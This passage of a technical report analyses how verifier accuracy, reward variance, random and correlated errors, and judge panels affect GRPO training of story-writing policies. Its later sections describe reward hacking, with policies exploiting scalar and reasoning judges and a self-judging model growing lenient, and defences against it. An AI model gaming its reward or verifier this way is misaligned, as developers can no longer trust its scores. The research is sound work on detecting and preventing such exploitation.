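| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the inaccurate rewards stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could begin to fall.

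After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation means little, because the team tested only a few reward models and had built one of them to be accurate but give compressed rewards.

The table also supports the concern about *LitBench*. Among the trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' responses had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that such models worked poorly for training a policy.

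In a second experiment with several policies and four publicly available reward models, the best reward model for training differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the largest reward variance always produced the largest gain in the score it assigned, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

These experiments all used scalar reward models. Li, Lei and colleagues tested more directly how well a generative verifier trains a policy. They trained one story-writing policy with their generative verifier and another with the less accurate scalar model, keeping the rest of their method the same. People preferred the stories from the policy trained with the generative verifier 62.7% of the time. The more accurate verifier produced the better policy here, unlike in *Writing-Zero*, where the less accurate one did.

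### What GRPO's division changes

The theorem concerns training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which omits that division. The division cancels the scale of the scores, so compressing them evenly doesn't slow GRPO down if the verifier has no noise and doesn't round.

The division is less effective when the variance is low because nearly all responses get the same score. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, calculate the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, for a pass/fail reward with pass rate $\rho$. In a large group it is

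$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{A}| = 2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

This is 1.00 when half the responses pass, 0.60 when one in ten passes, and 0.20 when one in a hundred passes. Without the division, the figures would be 0.50, 0.18 and 0.02. The division reduces the effect of low variance but does not remove it, and it has no effect in a tied group.

The theorem assumes that a response always gets the same reward, but a verifier's scores can be noisy. If a verifier scored stories at random, its scores would have a large variance, but the policy would learn nothing useful from them. GRPO would also amplify the noise in a compressed verifier's scores along with the real differences. To estimate the variance that isn't noise, a developer can score the same group twice and take the covariance of the two sets of scores, which on average equals $\text{Var}(q+b)$ if the noise is independent. This can be done in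 the same trial as the check for tied groups before training, and it should use stories from the policy that will learn from the verifier.

Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO when they compared public reward models, and they write that their theory's implications apply to GRPO. Those reward models differed in accuracy as well as variance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the division.

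### Whose judgement is the target?

Every measure of agreement uses someone's judgement as the standard. A verifier trained on Reddit votes learns what that community enjoys. Fein and colleagues analysed which features predicted the preferred story and found that readers tended to reward characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and self-referential stories, and to mark down long passages of world-building, which a fantasy publisher might want.

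Their best verifier also transferred poorly to five other writing benchmarks. These compare drafts and edits, many of them machine-written, and rely heavily on expert labels. The verifier was right 66.8% of the time on one benchmark, but only between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that "78% agreement with human preferences" can mean agreement with one group of people about one kind of story. They don't prove that experts and Reddit readers have unrelated tastes, because the texts differ as well as the judges.

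Expert judgements are a more deliberate choice of target, but expert labels are expensive. *LitBench* has almost 44,000 training pairs, about ten times as many as Li, Lei and colleagues got from screenwriters. To get more, the researchers added pairs on which several language models agreed in both presentation orders. Since Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet matched the screenwriters only 60% and 62% of the time, some of this extra data probably taught the verifier the models' preferences instead of the screenwriters'. The researchers acknowledge that even the human labels reflect the preferences of particular annotators.

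Averaging scores over many readers avoids depending on a few people, but it can hide a division between groups. Suppose 60% of readers give stories with quiet endings 9 and stories with twists 5, while the other 40% do the reverse. Quiet endings average 7.4 and twists 6.6. A policy trained to maximise the average will write quiet endings for everyone, and 40% of its readers will get stories they rate 5. If the policy had each reader's preference as input, it could write every reader a story they rate 9.

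### Training for distinct groups of readers

Wang, Peters and colleagues, who work at Apple, try to serve such groups separately. Their method, Personalized GRPO, gives the policy a description of the user along with the prompt and assigns each user to a cluster with similar preferences. It then compares each reward with the cluster's past rewards:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for cluster $p$. The program needs to store only three running numbers per cluster.

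The method is meant to correct for some preferences being easier to satisfy than others, but ordinary GRPO already does this. If one cluster's rewards average 0.8 and another's 0.3, a reward of 0.4 is poor for the first and good for the second, and comparing it with a single average for all users would discourage it in both cases. GRPO instead compares responses within a group, all for the same user, and subtracting the group's mean removes the difference between easy and hard clusters.

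The equation that connects the two methods shows what actually changes:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat{A}_i + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the ordinary advantage, and $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The first term restores the size of the gaps. Suppose a cluster's rewards have averaged 7 with a standard deviation of 1. If seven stories now score 7 and one scores 7.01, the best story's advantage is +0.01 instead of +2.65. The second term raises or lowers the whole group. If all eight stories score 8, each gets an advantage of +1, although the policy still can't learn which is best.

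Wang, Peters and colleagues also claim that their method corrects the weak signal from clusters with very high or very low pass rates, but it doesn't do so in their own example. If every prompt in a cluster has the same pass rate, the cluster's mean and standard deviation are those of a large group, and the average advantages are again 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00 for pass rates of 10%, 90% and 50%. The methods differ only when pass rates vary within a cluster or when groups are small.

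The experiments still show a modest benefit. In one, an eight-billion-parameter model predicted which of several films a user watched next from the user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 |
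| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that infers each user's preferences, was almost as accurate overall but nearly doubled the gap. An average over all users would have hidden this, so a developer who wants to serve several groups has to report accuracy for each group. Personalized GRPO narrowed the gap by only about a point, which suggests that it mostly improved the model for everyone.

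The restored gap sizes can't explain the whole gain, because the grouping also mattered. Random cluster labels removed the advantage over GRPO, and a single cluster did worse than ten. Around 20 clusters gave the smallest gap, while very large numbers left too little data in each cluster.

In three other tasks, the model wrote reviews or music descriptions and was rewarded for similarity to a reference text. On two of these tasks, a language model compared the results and preferred Personalized GRPO's texts in every cluster. None of the experiments used a generative verifier to supply rewards. A generative verifier could do this if its prompt described each group's tastes, but its agreement with each group's members would need to be tested separately.

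The method also requires a description of the reader. Without one, the policy has to write the same kind of story for everyone, and the developer has to decide whose preferences that story should follow.

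## How much error can a reward contain before training suffers?

A verifier will misjudge some stories even after the developer has decided whose preferences to follow. The effect on training is easiest to calculate when the reward is pass/fail and the errors are random.

### Random error in a pass/fail reward

Let $r$ be the reward a response deserves, 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the verifier gives it. The false-positive rate $a$ is the share of bad responses that pass, and the false-negative rate $b$ is the share of good responses that fail. (This $b$ is a rate, unlike the bias $b_i$ in the earlier formula.) A bad response earns $a$ on average and a good one earns $1-b$, so

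$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

Suppose the verifier passes 20% of bad stories ($a=0.2$) and fails 10% of good ones ($b=0.1$). Bad stories then earn 0.2 on average and good ones 0.9, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant 0.2, so the average update still favours good stories, with 0.7 of its original strength. If $a+b$ equals 1, good and bad stories earn the same on average and the policy learns nothing about quality. If $a+b$ exceeds 1, training favours bad stories. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, for example, bad stories earn 0.6 on average and good ones 0.5.

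The same arithmetic works for comparisons. Jia and colleagues' verifier picked the better of two creative texts 57.5% of the time, so both error rates are 0.425 and 15% of the signal remains.

All this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is good or bad. For example, the verifier must be no more likely to pass a long story than an equally good short one.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the remaining signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantages of good and bad responses differ by $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the verifier gives. For the verifier with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, in a large group, this gives:

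| Share of good responses | Difference without errors | Difference with errors | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

The loss is largest on hard prompts. If only one story in ten is good, two-thirds of the stories that pass don't deserve to.

Random errors also make each update less reliable. If all eight stories in a group are bad and each has a 20% chance of passing, all eight get the same reward only 17% of the time. Otherwise, the update pushes the policy in a random direction. These pushes average out, but only over many groups. When half the responses are good, a signal of 0.7 needs about twice as many responses ($1/0.7^2$) as an error-free reward to give an equally clear direction, and a signal of 0.15 needs about 44 times as many.

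Rad and colleagues predict that, as long as $a+b$ is below 1, random error affects how long training takes but not its final result. They assume unlimited training and no penalty for drift. To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when $1-a-b$ was positive and fell when it was negative, but two passes through the data were too few for the noisy runs to catch up. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, report final scores of 20.8 without errors and about 15 when $1-a-b$ was 0.3.

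In those runs, false positives did more harm (14.6) than false negatives (16.0). The formula suggests that this is because letting many bad responses pass increases $\sigma$, which shrinks the difference in advantage between good and bad responses. If one response in five is good, the difference is 0.63 when $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, and 0.82 when $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$.

### Flipped rewards in code

The most reassuring results come from programming, where a set of tests serves as the answer key. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In some randomly chosen groups of 16 programs, they reversed every test result. They then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems with the correct tests.

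| Groups with reversed results | Signal left, $1-a-b$ | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 90.0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9 |

The untrained model scored 48.7%. The gain at 50% is possible because the program still correctly penalized responses that contained no code block. Comparing the runs at the same late steps gives similar results, with losses below one point up to 20% and about two points at 30%. But the uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

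Reversing a whole group is also an unusual error, because a verifier that scores each story separately will usually misjudge only some of them. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual programs instead of 10% of groups, the best score fell to 86.4%, from 90.0% without errors. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 85.4%. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

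Ties may explain much of the difference. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing the whole group marks all 16 as failures, so the group still ties and does no harm. Reversing each program's result with 10% probability breaks the tie 81% of the time. If only one program is marked as a failure, its advantage is −3.87. Groups in which every program is correct become common late in training, so individual errors do more damage as the policy improves.

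The remaining evidence from tasks with answer keys is mixed. On multiple-choice science questions, Plesner and colleagues' model did as well with rewards reversed in 30% of groups as with none reversed, in one run each. In a maths study by Lv and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, one model scored 72.0% with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, against 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. When El Mansouri and colleagues reversed rewards independently, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, so no single error rate can be called safe, even with an answer key.

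Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87.1%, close to the result with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing tests, but the smaller one approved more failing ones.

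### Cheap verifiers for professional advice

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. These questions have no answer key, so they are closer to the subject of this report. Verifiers judged, yes or no, whether each answer met each criterion in an expert rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of these verdicts.

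The researchers judged these verifiers against three other language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each model graded responses, and the researchers averaged the results. The same three models scored the trained policies. The only human check was by two experts, who reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors. All three models agreed on 81.5% of criteria, so the standard is uncertain for the other 18.5%.

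The table shows six of the 12 verifiers and the scores of the policies they trained on difficult medical questions from HealthBench. The third column is an approximate calculation from the verifiers' accuracy, precision and recall.

| Verifier | Agreement with the three models | Signal left, $1-a-b$ | 8B policy (%) | 1.7B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.7 | 34 | 26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.6 | 28 | 21 |
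| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.6 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.3 | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.1 | 21 | 3 |
| No training | – | – | 16 | 8 |

The policies' scores follow the third column only loosely, so random error alone does not explain them. Qwen3 Next 80B had about half as much signal as GPT oss 20B, yet it trained an equally good 8B policy. Qwen3 8B looked about as accurate as Gemma 4 26B, but the policies it trained ended up worse than with no training. Plesner and colleagues could not explain that failure. They made no controlled repeat runs, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but a 26-point gap is hard to explain that way.

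Their conclusion about cost is better supported. Across the three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point below those trained with the best verifier tested. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost \$0.45 with Gemma, compared with \$133.20 with Claude under a more thorough procedure. However, they picked Gemma after seeing the results and did not train any policy with Claude as the verifier.

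A rubric can make a reward more tolerant of wrong verdicts. Suppose one answer meets eight of 12 equally weighted criteria, another meets four, and each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The better answer then scores higher about 83% of the time, ties about 10% and loses about 7%. Correlated errors would reduce this tolerance.

The choice of policy may also make verifiers look better than they are. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a maths test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. All the policies in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* were Qwen models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis used at least one Qwen model. LFM2 24B's verdicts were close to guesses, so they may have contributed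 little to the five-point gain of the 8B policy it trained.

### Errors that depend on the response

Two verifiers can have the same error rates and still train very different policies. Take a verifier that is too generous to long stories and too harsh on short ones:

| Story | Chance of passing if good | Chance of passing if bad | Average reward if half are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100% | 40% | 0.7 |
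| Short | 80% | 0% | 0.4 |

If half of the good stories and half of the bad ones are long, this verifier passes 20% of bad stories and fails 10% of good ones, the same rates as the first verifier. Good stories still earn 0.7 more than bad ones on average. But long stories earn 0.3 more than short ones, although they are no better, so training pushes towards length as well as quality. A policy can also add length much more easily than it can improve a plot. Averaging repeated judgements would measure the 0.3 gap more precisely without reducing it.

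Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that a policy can learn to seek out can stop its progress or make it collapse. Errors tied to particular questions fall in between. Zhu and Kang, for instance, replaced correct maths answers with the model's own wrong answers. Scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

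In a study by Yan and colleagues, also in the synthesis, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. This result is harder to explain by random error. If right and wrong answers were equally common, an accuracy of 81% would leave 0.62 of the signal, and purely random errors at that rate should only have slowed learning. The judges probably made the same mistakes repeatedly, although an uneven mix of right and wrong answers could also have left less signal.

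Error rates measured before training can also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's. If it also rejected more than 17% of the strong model's correct answers, it would accept wrong answers more often than correct ones, reversing the training signal. These figures come from comparing different models, so they don't show how quickly the verifier's error rate would rise as a single policy trains.

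### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, solving the first equation for $r$ gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, the correction changes a pass to 1.14 and a fail to −0.29. Good stories then receive 1 on average and bad ones 0, as they should. But GRPO standardises the rewards, which cancels any such shift and rescaling, so the correction must come after that step. Even then, it enlarges the random errors along with the signal, especially when $1-a-b$ is close to zero.

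Correcting for the errors of real verifiers has brought modest gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, a correction by Cai and colleagues added 1.2 to 2.8 points in maths. The correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimated by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in maths after estimating error rates from labelled examples. Cai and colleagues' type of correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answers, even with the true error rates, because those errors depended on the question.

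The correction would fail in the same way for the verifier that favours length. Correcting its rewards with the overall error rates would restore the gap between good and bad stories to 1, but it would also raise the bonus for length from 0.3 to 0.43. To remove the bonus, the developer would need separate error rates for long and short stories, and would have to know in advance to separate them by length.

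### Why a panel adds less than it seems

Using several judges might also help, since different models may make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $r$, a panel of $n$ judges is worth

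$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. (Here $r$ is a correlation, not a reward.) This is the earlier formula for the average of correlated verdicts in another form. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

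The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. On RewardBench, where the task is to choose the preferred response, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes and reached 92.7% accuracy, while its best judge reached 95.5%.

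Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than across them, and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456. More elaborate ways to combine the votes, including weighting judges by their accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

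A panel could still help break ties, because nine yes-or-no votes can produce ten scores. None of these experiments used a panel as a training reward, and Kohli did not test judgements of open-ended writing. The correlation could be lower for such writing if models differ more in taste than in logic, or higher if they have learned the same ideas of good style.

Shared errors are also a problem for evaluation. If the three frontier models in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* were as correlated as Kohli's judges, they would count as about 1.7 independent judges. They might also share errors with the verifier used in training, in which case a policy could score well with outputs that all of these models rate more highly than people would.

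### Errors shared by a whole group

A verifier's errors can also be correlated across the responses it scores. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined almost 25,000 groups of eight maths answers from a small Qwen model, scored by rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530. At that correlation, eight answers average out the checker's mistakes only as well as 1.70 independent ones would. Part of the correlation may reflect problem difficulty, which Xin did not separate from the effects of answer format.

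In GRPO, an error does less harm when it affects every answer in a group equally than when it affects only some of them. If a checker wrongly rejects all eight answers because they contain fractions, their rewards tie and the policy learns nothing from the group, but it doesn't learn anything false. A bias towards length does more harm because it usually affects only some of the answers.

### How far this carries over to subjective tasks

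The arithmetic of random error is not specific to code, so a policy that writes stories should also tolerate some of it. But the error rates that did little harm in code are a poor guide to how much. In Plesner and colleagues' code experiments, reducing the signal to 0.4 lowered the score by about two points, and reducing it to 0.2 lowered it by about eight. The best verifier on *LitBench* was right on 78% of pairs, which corresponds to a signal of 0.56, and the best one on the screenwriters' pairs was right on 68.3%, which corresponds to 0.37. Verifiers for fiction therefore already make much of the error that training can tolerate. This comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because some of the apparent errors are disagreements between readers, which matter less if the target is the average reader.

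The kind of error matters more than the amount. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the policy could not earn extra reward by writing programs in a particular style. On subjective tasks, errors often depend on visible features of the output. The reward model that favoured dark images did so throughout training, and the scalar model in *Writing-Zero* rewarded long responses that contained self-praise.

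In the legal and financial runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the average answer also grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000, whichever verifier supplied the reward. Some of this growth may have been useful, since longer answers can meet more of a rubric's criteria. We can't tell from the scores, because the models that gave them may also be biased toward long answers.

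Code also has real tests, which revealed that the policy trained with the small judge had begun to decline even though the judge's scores were rising. A developer training a policy to write stories has no such tests and would need people to read some of the output.

The medical results are the best evidence that training can tolerate reward errors when there is no answer key. They show that a verifier can disagree with stronger models on about one criterion in five and still train a policy that those models rate highly. This is useful for tasks with detailed expert rubrics, but it does not establish a safe error rate for fiction, where the criteria are vaguer and style counts for more. An overall error rate is also not enough to choose a verifier for fiction. A developer could have people label a sample of the policy's stories as good or bad, then calculate $a$ and $b$ separately for long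 and short ones. For the verifier in the example, the false-positive rate would be 40% for long stories and 0% for short ones, even though the average is 20%.

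## What happens when the model learns to exploit the verifier?

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates on responses collected before training. Training then changes the responses, because the policy writes more of whatever the verifier scores highly, including both good responses and ones the verifier overrates. If the overrated responses were rare before training, they had little effect on the measured error rates.

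Suppose a policy writes ordinary stories 89.9% of the time, good ones 10% and a strange kind 0.1%. The verifier correctly gives the ordinary stories 6 and the good ones 8, but it gives the strange ones 10 when they deserve 2. A test on 1,000 of the policy's stories would include about one strange story, so the verifier would look almost perfect.

If training also penalises drift from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty is

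$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the score, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A weaker penalty lets the policy drift further:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of strange stories | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 3% | 7.00 | 6.74 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 8.45 | 5.89 |
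| 0.25 | 97% | 9.93 | 2.20 |

A little drift improves quality, because good stories become more common while strange ones are still rare. With more drift, quality falls while the score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was still improving.

This pattern is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) documented it, and later studies copied its set-up. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels pairs of responses. A smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels and supplies the reward, while the gold model only measures the result. As optimisation continues, the proxy's scores keep rising, but the gold scores level off or fall, especially when the proxy learned from few labels.

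Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this set-up to track a proxy's accuracy during training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to write summaries, using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. As the policy drifted, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's summaries fell towards 50%, the same as guessing. Comparisons between weak and strong models had already suggested that measured error rates become outdated, and here it happened within a single run.

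### Judges that reason before they score

Those proxies were scalar models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of experiment with generative verifiers to test whether a judge that reasons is harder to exploit.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its judgements. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, then trained with GRPO on a reward that shrank with the square of the error. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. To avoid ties, the reward was the judge's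 expected score instead of the score it printed.

Nearly all the policies ended up with almost the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but the gold judge's scores varied much more across policies. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores during policy training |
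|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually declined |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually declined |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Eventually declined |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judges' agreement before training was almost useless for predicting which ones would fail. The third and fourth judges had nearly the same agreement but opposite outcomes, and the judge with the highest agreement failed. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline, and a penalty for drift didn't prevent it either.

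Liu, Yu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from a policy trained with a reasoning judge and found that it consistently exploited the judges instead of answering well, although the gold scores alone suggested that reasoning had solved the problem. The gold judge missed this even after several changes to its instructions. GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, missed it too. It scored this eight-billion-parameter policy at 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies that started from the other two models did less well on that benchmark.

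Reasoning therefore changed which judges the policy could exploit. A policy trained with a non-reasoning judge found weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so its gold scores fell and exposed the problem. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, and they probably picked up its weaknesses too. The judge that learned to reason by GRPO alone fits this explanation, because it never saw the gold judge's reasoning and its policies' gold scores also fell.

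The length of the reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge trained to imitate reasoning of about 43 tokens on average reached an agreement of 79.9, but policies trained with it exploited it more severely than policies trained with a judge that wrote about 200 tokens exploited theirs. Only the judge that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens led to consistently high gold scores. In a smaller experiment, using pairwise judges did not prevent exploitation either. The policy trained with the reasoning judge again did very well on Arena-Hard by exploiting the judge, and training took roughly six times as long.

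### Updating the verifier

A fixed verifier keeps its weaknesses for the whole training run. Retraining it on the policy's latest responses could remove them. Razin and colleagues' experiments support this, since their reward models were better at judging the policy after training on its responses. But retraining can also change the standard by which the verifier judges responses.

The risk is greatest when the same model writes and judges the responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions while judging its own responses against a checklist. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently. Without safeguards, its score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and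 colleagues attribute this to the judge approving almost everything, which would give the responses in nearly every group the same reward.

They added three safeguards:

1. The model judges each checklist item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes".
2. The model keeps training as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. For the recent responses, the label comes from the model's votes, and it skips items on which the votes were too evenly split.
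3. A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item.

The accuracy of the 75% rule depends on the number of votes. With three votes, all three must be "yes". Suppose the judge votes "yes" 90% of the time on items that the response meets and 20% of the time on items that it doesn't. Three independent votes would then pass 73% of the items that are met and 0.8% of those that aren't. With eight votes, six must be "yes", and the figures become 96% and 0.1%. Extra votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

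If a response meets four items out of five, the penalty also discourages the four correct approvals, which may be why a penalty weight of 0.1 worked better than 0.5 (75.6% against 74.8%). Adding the model's recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and going from three votes to eight raised it to 77.0%. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of about one point may be due to chance.

The same study offers an indirect comparison with frozen verifiers:

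| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| The policy itself, best safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2 |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0 |

The updated verifier did better than a frozen copy of the same model, but it also had labelled examples to learn from, and the runs differ in length. The safeguarded run stopped at step 100, so we don't know whether the safeguards would have held until step 400. The stronger frozen verifiers did far better than either, with no sign of overoptimisation by step 500. At least on this task, a developer with access to a much stronger model would therefore gain more from using it as the verifier than from updating a weak one.

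The task is also favourable because a program can check every requirement in IFEval, which makes reliable labels for the judge easy to get. For short stories, people would have to supply the labels. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks may not split into separate pass-or-fail items, and leave open-ended writing to future work.

Developers could avoid the conflict of interest by using a separate verifier and occasionally retraining it on new human labels of the policy's latest stories. But a 7 from the new version may not mean the same as a 7 from the old one, so the reward curve would no longer show progress across the change. None of the experiments here tested this arrangement.

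### Discounting doubtful scores

Another defence leaves the verifier alone and gives less weight to scores that look unreliable. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, have two judges score each response. The first supplies the reward. The second only indicates how far to trust it, through the gap $D$, which is the first score minus the second. In their medical experiment, the weight of a response is

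$$w = \exp\!\big(-2\,\max(0,\; D/0.1 - 1.645)\big)$$

A gap of 0.1 leaves the weight at 1. A gap of 0.2 cuts it to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 to 0.07. If the second judge gives the higher score, the response keeps its full weight, because the method targets only overrating.

The stage at which a weight is applied affects the other stories in the group. Suppose seven stories score 0 and an overrated one scores 1. Ordinary GRPO gives the overrated story an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Multiplying the overrated story's advantage by a weight of $w = 0.07$ afterwards would nearly remove the push towards it, but the other seven would still get −0.38 because of its unreliable score. Tian and colleagues instead apply the weights when they estimate the group's average and spread. They prove that this limits the size of the others' advantages to $w/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of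 stories in the group. The limit here is 0.01. If most of a group looks doubtful, a further factor shrinks the update for the whole group.

They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward using a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the second score without a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, judged the results on the difficult questions from HealthBench.

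| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Difference between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credits | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The independent score rose although the training score fell slightly, which is what a defence against exploitation should produce. But most of the overrating remained. The results come from a single checkpoint, and the comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't show whether averaging the two judges' scores would have worked as well. The method also doubles the number of judgements.

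SignCert-PO, a method from Ono and colleagues, requires only one reward model. They argue that the worst errors are those that flip the sign of an advantage, because the policy then learns the opposite of what it should. The method estimates how easily such a flip could happen.

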